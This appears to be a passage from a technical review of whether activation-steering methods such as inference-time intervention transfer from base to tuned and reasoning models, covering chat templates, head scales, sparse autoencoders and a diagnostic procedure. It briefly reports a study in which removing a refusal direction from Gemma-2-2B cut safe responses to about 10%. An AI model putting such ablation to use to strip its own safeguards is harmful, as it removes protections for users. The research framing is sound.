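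The template can also change where researchers read the activations. ITI reads them at the last token of the answer. Many templates put an end-of-turn marker after the answer, so code that takes the last token of the formatted text would read the activations at the marker instead.

Transfer results are hard to interpret when both the model and the reading position differ, as they do in *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers approximated the refusal direction in the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B twice, once with the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the tuned model and once with the 64 that responded most in the base model. Removing the tuned-model approximation from the tuned model cut its share of safe responses from about 100% to 10%, while removing the base-model approximation cut it only to about 70%.

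Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning changed when the features activate. But they read the tuned model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the request, so some of the difference may come from the format. Choosing a third set of features in the tuned model with the base model's format would show how much of the difference is due to format.

### Separating format from weights

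In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template. They tested eight base models and their tuned versions, running each tuned model with and without its chat template. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked about it, and measured recall as the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer.

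| Model | Base, plain text (%) | Tuned, plain text (%) | Tuned, chat template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.9 | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| The model most affected by its template | 100 | 99.3 | 84.7 |

The first two columns differ only in weights and the last two only in format, so each comparison isolates one effect. The template lowered recall in all eight pairs, by 0.2 to 14.6 points, while the change in weights lowered it in only four, by at most 2.8 points. A researcher who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed the loss to the new weights, although most of it appears when the template is present.

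To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured attention in a middle layer just before the model wrote its first answer token. They used the head that attends most to the user's text when there is no template. In every model tested, this head gave less attention to the user's text and more to the start of the assistant's reply when the template was present. They excluded attention to the template tokens themselves and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so this shift is in addition to any attention the template tokens receive.

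The way the heads were selected probably exaggerates the fall. A head chosen because it has the highest attention in one condition will tend to have less in any other, even if the template has no particular effect on it. Choosing the head on one set of prompts and measuring it on another would remove some of this bias.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the shift in attention causes the loss. In one head per layer, they reduced attention to everything except the user's text. In Llama 2-Chat 13B, this raised recall from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template, recovering a little under half of the loss. They chose the size of the reduction using the same test, which may overstate the gain. On questions that also require arithmetic, the score fell slightly, from 46.2 to 45.8.

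When the format stays the same, tuning seems to change attention much less. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compares attention in LLaMA with attention in Alpaca and Vicuna on ordinary sentences. Only Vicuna 13B differed from its base model by more than the study's reference level, and adding an instruction before each sentence did not change this result.

Tests on plain text can miss real changes in the tuned model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B have similar activations on web text, but that their later layers differ on instructions. Plain text is therefore useful for isolating the effect of format, but a vector that works on it also needs testing in the format people will use.

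Prompt format can reverse a conclusion about tuning. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tuning seemed to make four of six models more likely to follow a misleading hint when the prompts were in chat format. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change.

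The same study also changed the format without changing any weights. It put eight unrelated exchanges before each question given to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. When the exchanges were chat turns, hints changed 46% of the answers that the model otherwise got right, but they changed none when the same text had no chat roles. The figures for Gemma-2-2B were 17% and 0%. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on ITI's truthfulness heads.

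### When a head's spread changes

ITI shifts each head by $\alpha\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the chosen direction. Suppose $\alpha$ is 15, the direction stays the same, and $\sigma$ rises from 0.2 in the base model to 0.4 after instruction tuning.

| Source of $\sigma$ | Size of the shift | Shift in the tuned model's standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
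| Base model | 15 × 0.2 = 3 | 7.5 |
| Measured again after tuning | 15 × 0.4 = 6 | 15 |

Measuring $\sigma$ again restores the intended shift of 15 standard deviations, but whether that is better depends on why the spread doubled. Suppose the head's average outputs on true and false answers were 0.3 apart in the base model, so the original shift of 3 was ten times this gap. If tuning doubled the head's output, the gap is now 0.6, and the new shift of 6 is again ten times the gap, while the old shift is only five times. If tuning only added scatter, the gap is still 0.3. The old shift is then still ten times the gap, but the new one is 20 times and may damage the answers.

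With a single head, a search over $\alpha$ can correct for using the base model's $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ has doubled, for example, the old value with an $\alpha$ of 30 gives the same shift as the new value with an $\alpha$ of 15. With many heads, the search often can't correct the error. If $\sigma$ doubles in one head and halves in another, the old values make the first head's shift too small relative to the second's by a factor of four, and changing $\alpha$ can't fix that ratio because it multiplies both shifts by the same number.

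Plotting the score against $\alpha$ helps distinguish a scale problem from a bad direction, which a test at one value of $\alpha$ cannot do. If every head's scale changed by the same factor, the transferred vectors reach the same best score as refitted ones, but at a different $\alpha$. If the directions are wrong, the transferred vectors stay below that score at every $\alpha$.

Studies of vectors in the residual stream show how far apart suitable strengths can be. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) argues that a raw $\alpha$ is not comparable across layers or models, because the size of the residual stream varies. It therefore also reports the ratio

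$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\, m}{r}$$

where $m$ is the length of the steering vector before $\alpha$ multiplies it and $r$ is the typical length of the residual vector in that layer.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to match interventions in a Llama model and a Qwen model, where strengths of 2 and 60 had similar effects on behaviour. The Qwen model ran with its weights compressed to four bits, and its residual vectors in layer 10 were about 430 long, compared with about 50 in uncompressed models. The study attributes the greater length to compression. That would be surprising, since compression is meant to leave a model's activations nearly unchanged, but the possibility is a good reason to load the base and tuned models in the same numerical format before comparing strengths.

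The factor of 30 between these two models' strengths doesn't show how much tuning changes scale, because the models come from different families. Measuring that change for ITI requires only running a base model and its tuned version on the same text, recording the chosen heads' outputs, and comparing each head's $\sigma$ in the two models.

### How much the model has changed

Large changes to the weights could make the base model's coordinates useless in the tuned one. Experiments with sparse autoencoders test this more broadly than a single vector can. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

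$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active, $b$ is a constant vector and $\hat x$ is the reconstructed activation. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. If a dictionary learned from the base model also reconstructs the tuned model's activations accurately, the two models still share much of their coordinate system.

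Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 directions at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from pretraining text to conversations, while keeping the base model, increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

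*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives a similar result for Gemma 2 2B. Replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the prediction error by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model.

The original Gemma 2B is the exception. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, an AI safety course project, compares it with Mistral-7B. The Mistral model was fine-tuned on mathematics. The Gemma model went through an extra stage of training, instruction tuning, before it was fine-tuned on Python code.

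| Measure | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations, base and tuned | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Added prediction error, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added prediction error, tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained, tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |

A value of −10.27 means the squared error was more than 11 times the variance, so predicting the average activation for every token would have been far more accurate. The extra training on code does not fully explain this failure, since the project cites earlier work in which a dictionary from the original Gemma 2B also failed on Google's instruction-tuned version. That work found that the weights of the two versions differed by an unusually large amount, and proposed this as the cause.

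This explanation fits the Vicuna family, where the weight changes were small and head scores stayed similar. But one failure isn't enough to establish how large a change has to be before transfer fails. The name of a training stage also doesn't reliably indicate how much that stage changes the weights. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that Tulu-3's final reinforcement learning stage changed the weights 45 times less at 70B than at 8B.

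For attention heads, the results suggest a quick check before a transfer. A researcher can run the base and tuned models on the same text and compare each head's outputs. A similarity as low as Gemma's would be a strong warning, because there would be little reason to expect a vector fitted in the base model's coordinates to work in the tuned model.

High similarity is weaker evidence that an intervention will transfer. The dictionaries describe the residual stream, where a change in the 48 of 1,024 heads that ITI uses could be too small to notice. Reconstruction error also depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, and the truthfulness direction may not be one of them. The Gemma and Mistral comparison covers one layer in each model and does not test head activations.

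The error and variance figures in the Gemma and Mistral project also exclude the tokens with the largest activations, fewer than 1% of the total, because the dictionaries reconstructed them so badly. These activations might be important, because earlier work found that many of them occur at the start-of-text marker, which receives much of the attention in many heads.

A tuned model may use different directions from the base model on the same text, even when the two share coordinates. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical tokens and examined the 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations differed most. The base model's dictionary still described the tuned model's activations fairly well, but the overlap between the two models' active directions was only 0.1 to 0.5. They rescaled each model's activations first, so their test would not detect a difference in scale.

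Small weight changes can also defeat an intervention. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, yet in some cases much of the original behaviour came back, probably because the fine-tuning worked around the edit instead of removing it. The edited "honest LLaMA" models also store ITI's biases in their weights, so someone could fine-tune one of them, find the biases intact and wrongly assume that they still make the model more truthful.

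### Models trained to reason

Two models from the same base can respond very differently to steering. Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, wrote 470 questions that tempt people into errors such as ignoring base rates. They compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning-trained ones from the same family:

- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B
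- OLMo-3 Instruct and OLMo-3 Think, at 7B and 32B
- Qwen-3-8B with its thinking mode off and on

Steering results are reported only for the Llama pair. The steering direction came from a linear probe and was added to the model's activations at strengths from −5 to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of answers containing the error fell steadily from 69% at −5 to 31% at 5, a drop of 37.5 points before rounding. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering was tried at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The share varied by only 5.0 points, with no steady trend, although a probe could still detect the bias.

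This comparison starts from an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Llama-3.1-8B on a reasoning model's answers, so neither model in the pair was trained from the other. The vector would have to work despite the differences created by two separate kinds of training. A vector from their shared base model might transfer better or worse.

It is also unclear whether this is a failure of transfer. Liu and Sreedhar tested the layer where R1-Distill's own probe did best, which suggests that they fitted a new probe in that model. If they also steered with the new probe's direction, then even a refitted vector failed, and the problem is how the method works in reasoning models.

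Scale may be part of the explanation. Each vector had a length of 1 before it was multiplied by the strength, regardless of the size of the model's activations. The 5-point range came from layer 31, the last layer, where residual vectors are usually longest, so a fixed shift is relatively small. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to fixed vectors of this kind and don't rule out that calibrated vectors would work.

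R1-Distill-Llama-8B does respond to other vectors. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used vectors fitted in that model to steer how much it reasons, and found it more sensitive to steering strength than the study's main models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) also used refitted vectors in R1-Distill models, to control behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. The failure is therefore specific to this bias direction or to how Liu and Sreedhar applied it.

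A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which gives it many chances to correct the effect of a fixed intervention. Liu and Sreedhar also found that the separation between biased and unbiased cases changes during the reasoning. ITI adds the same vector at every token, so a direction that suits the start of the chain may be wrong by the end.

Transfer can also appear to fail because the error is already rare in the tuned model. The error affected the Instruct version of OLMo-3 32B in 19.6% of cases and the Think version in 0.4%. No intervention could reduce 0.4% by much, so even a vector that still worked perfectly would have little measurable effect on the Think version.

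Reasoning training can also change which heads matter. *Thinking Sparks!* compares Qwen2.5-Math models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and finds that about two thirds of the heads in the original circuits remain active. A head set from the original model would therefore include some heads that the new circuit doesn't use and miss the ones that training added.

Being in a circuit is an imperfect guide to a head's importance. In the distilled 1.5B model, disabling a small group of new heads lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Disabling a small group found only in the original model's circuit lowered it more, to 53.0%, so some heads that had apparently dropped out were still useful. In the 7B model, disabling the new heads raised the score on one test from 40.0% to 53.3%, though that test has only 30 problems.

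With GRPO, the set of new heads keeps changing during training, and heads that join the circuit early often drop out later. A head set chosen at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at the next.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When a transferred intervention performs poorly, the experimenter can replace one part of it at a time. The order matters because refitting the vectors in the tuned model also adapts them to its format and remeasures $\sigma$. If refitting comes first and the score recovers, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible.

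1. **Match the format.** Run both models on the same plain text, with activations read at the same word, and compare the result with the untouched tuned model in plain text. If the intervention works there but not with the chat template, the format is the problem.
2. **Measure $\sigma$ again.** Keep the base model's heads and directions, and replace each head's standard deviation with the tuned model's.
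3. **Retune $\alpha$.** Try a wide range of strengths on validation questions.
4. **Refit the vectors.** Keep the base model's heads, but compute new directions from the tuned model's outputs.
5. **Refit the heads.** Score all the heads again and choose a new set. Any further gain comes from heads that the base model's ranking missed.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate possible results. Each gain is relative to the unmodified tuned model in the same format.

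| Intervention in the tuned model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Everything from the base model, chat template | 2 |
| Everything from the base model, plain text | 6 |
| $\sigma$ measured again | 8 |
| $\alpha$ retuned | 12 |
| Vectors refitted | 18 |
| Heads refitted | 20 |

In this case, the format accounts for 4 of the 18 missing points, scale for 6, the vectors for 6 and the choice of heads for 2. The exact split depends on the order of the steps, because the causes can interact. Differences of two points are also hard to measure, because a score near 50% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The experimenter should therefore compare conditions question by question rather than by total score.

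If the fully refitted intervention also fails, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer, because the method may not suit the model, or the model may have almost no errors of that kind left to correct.
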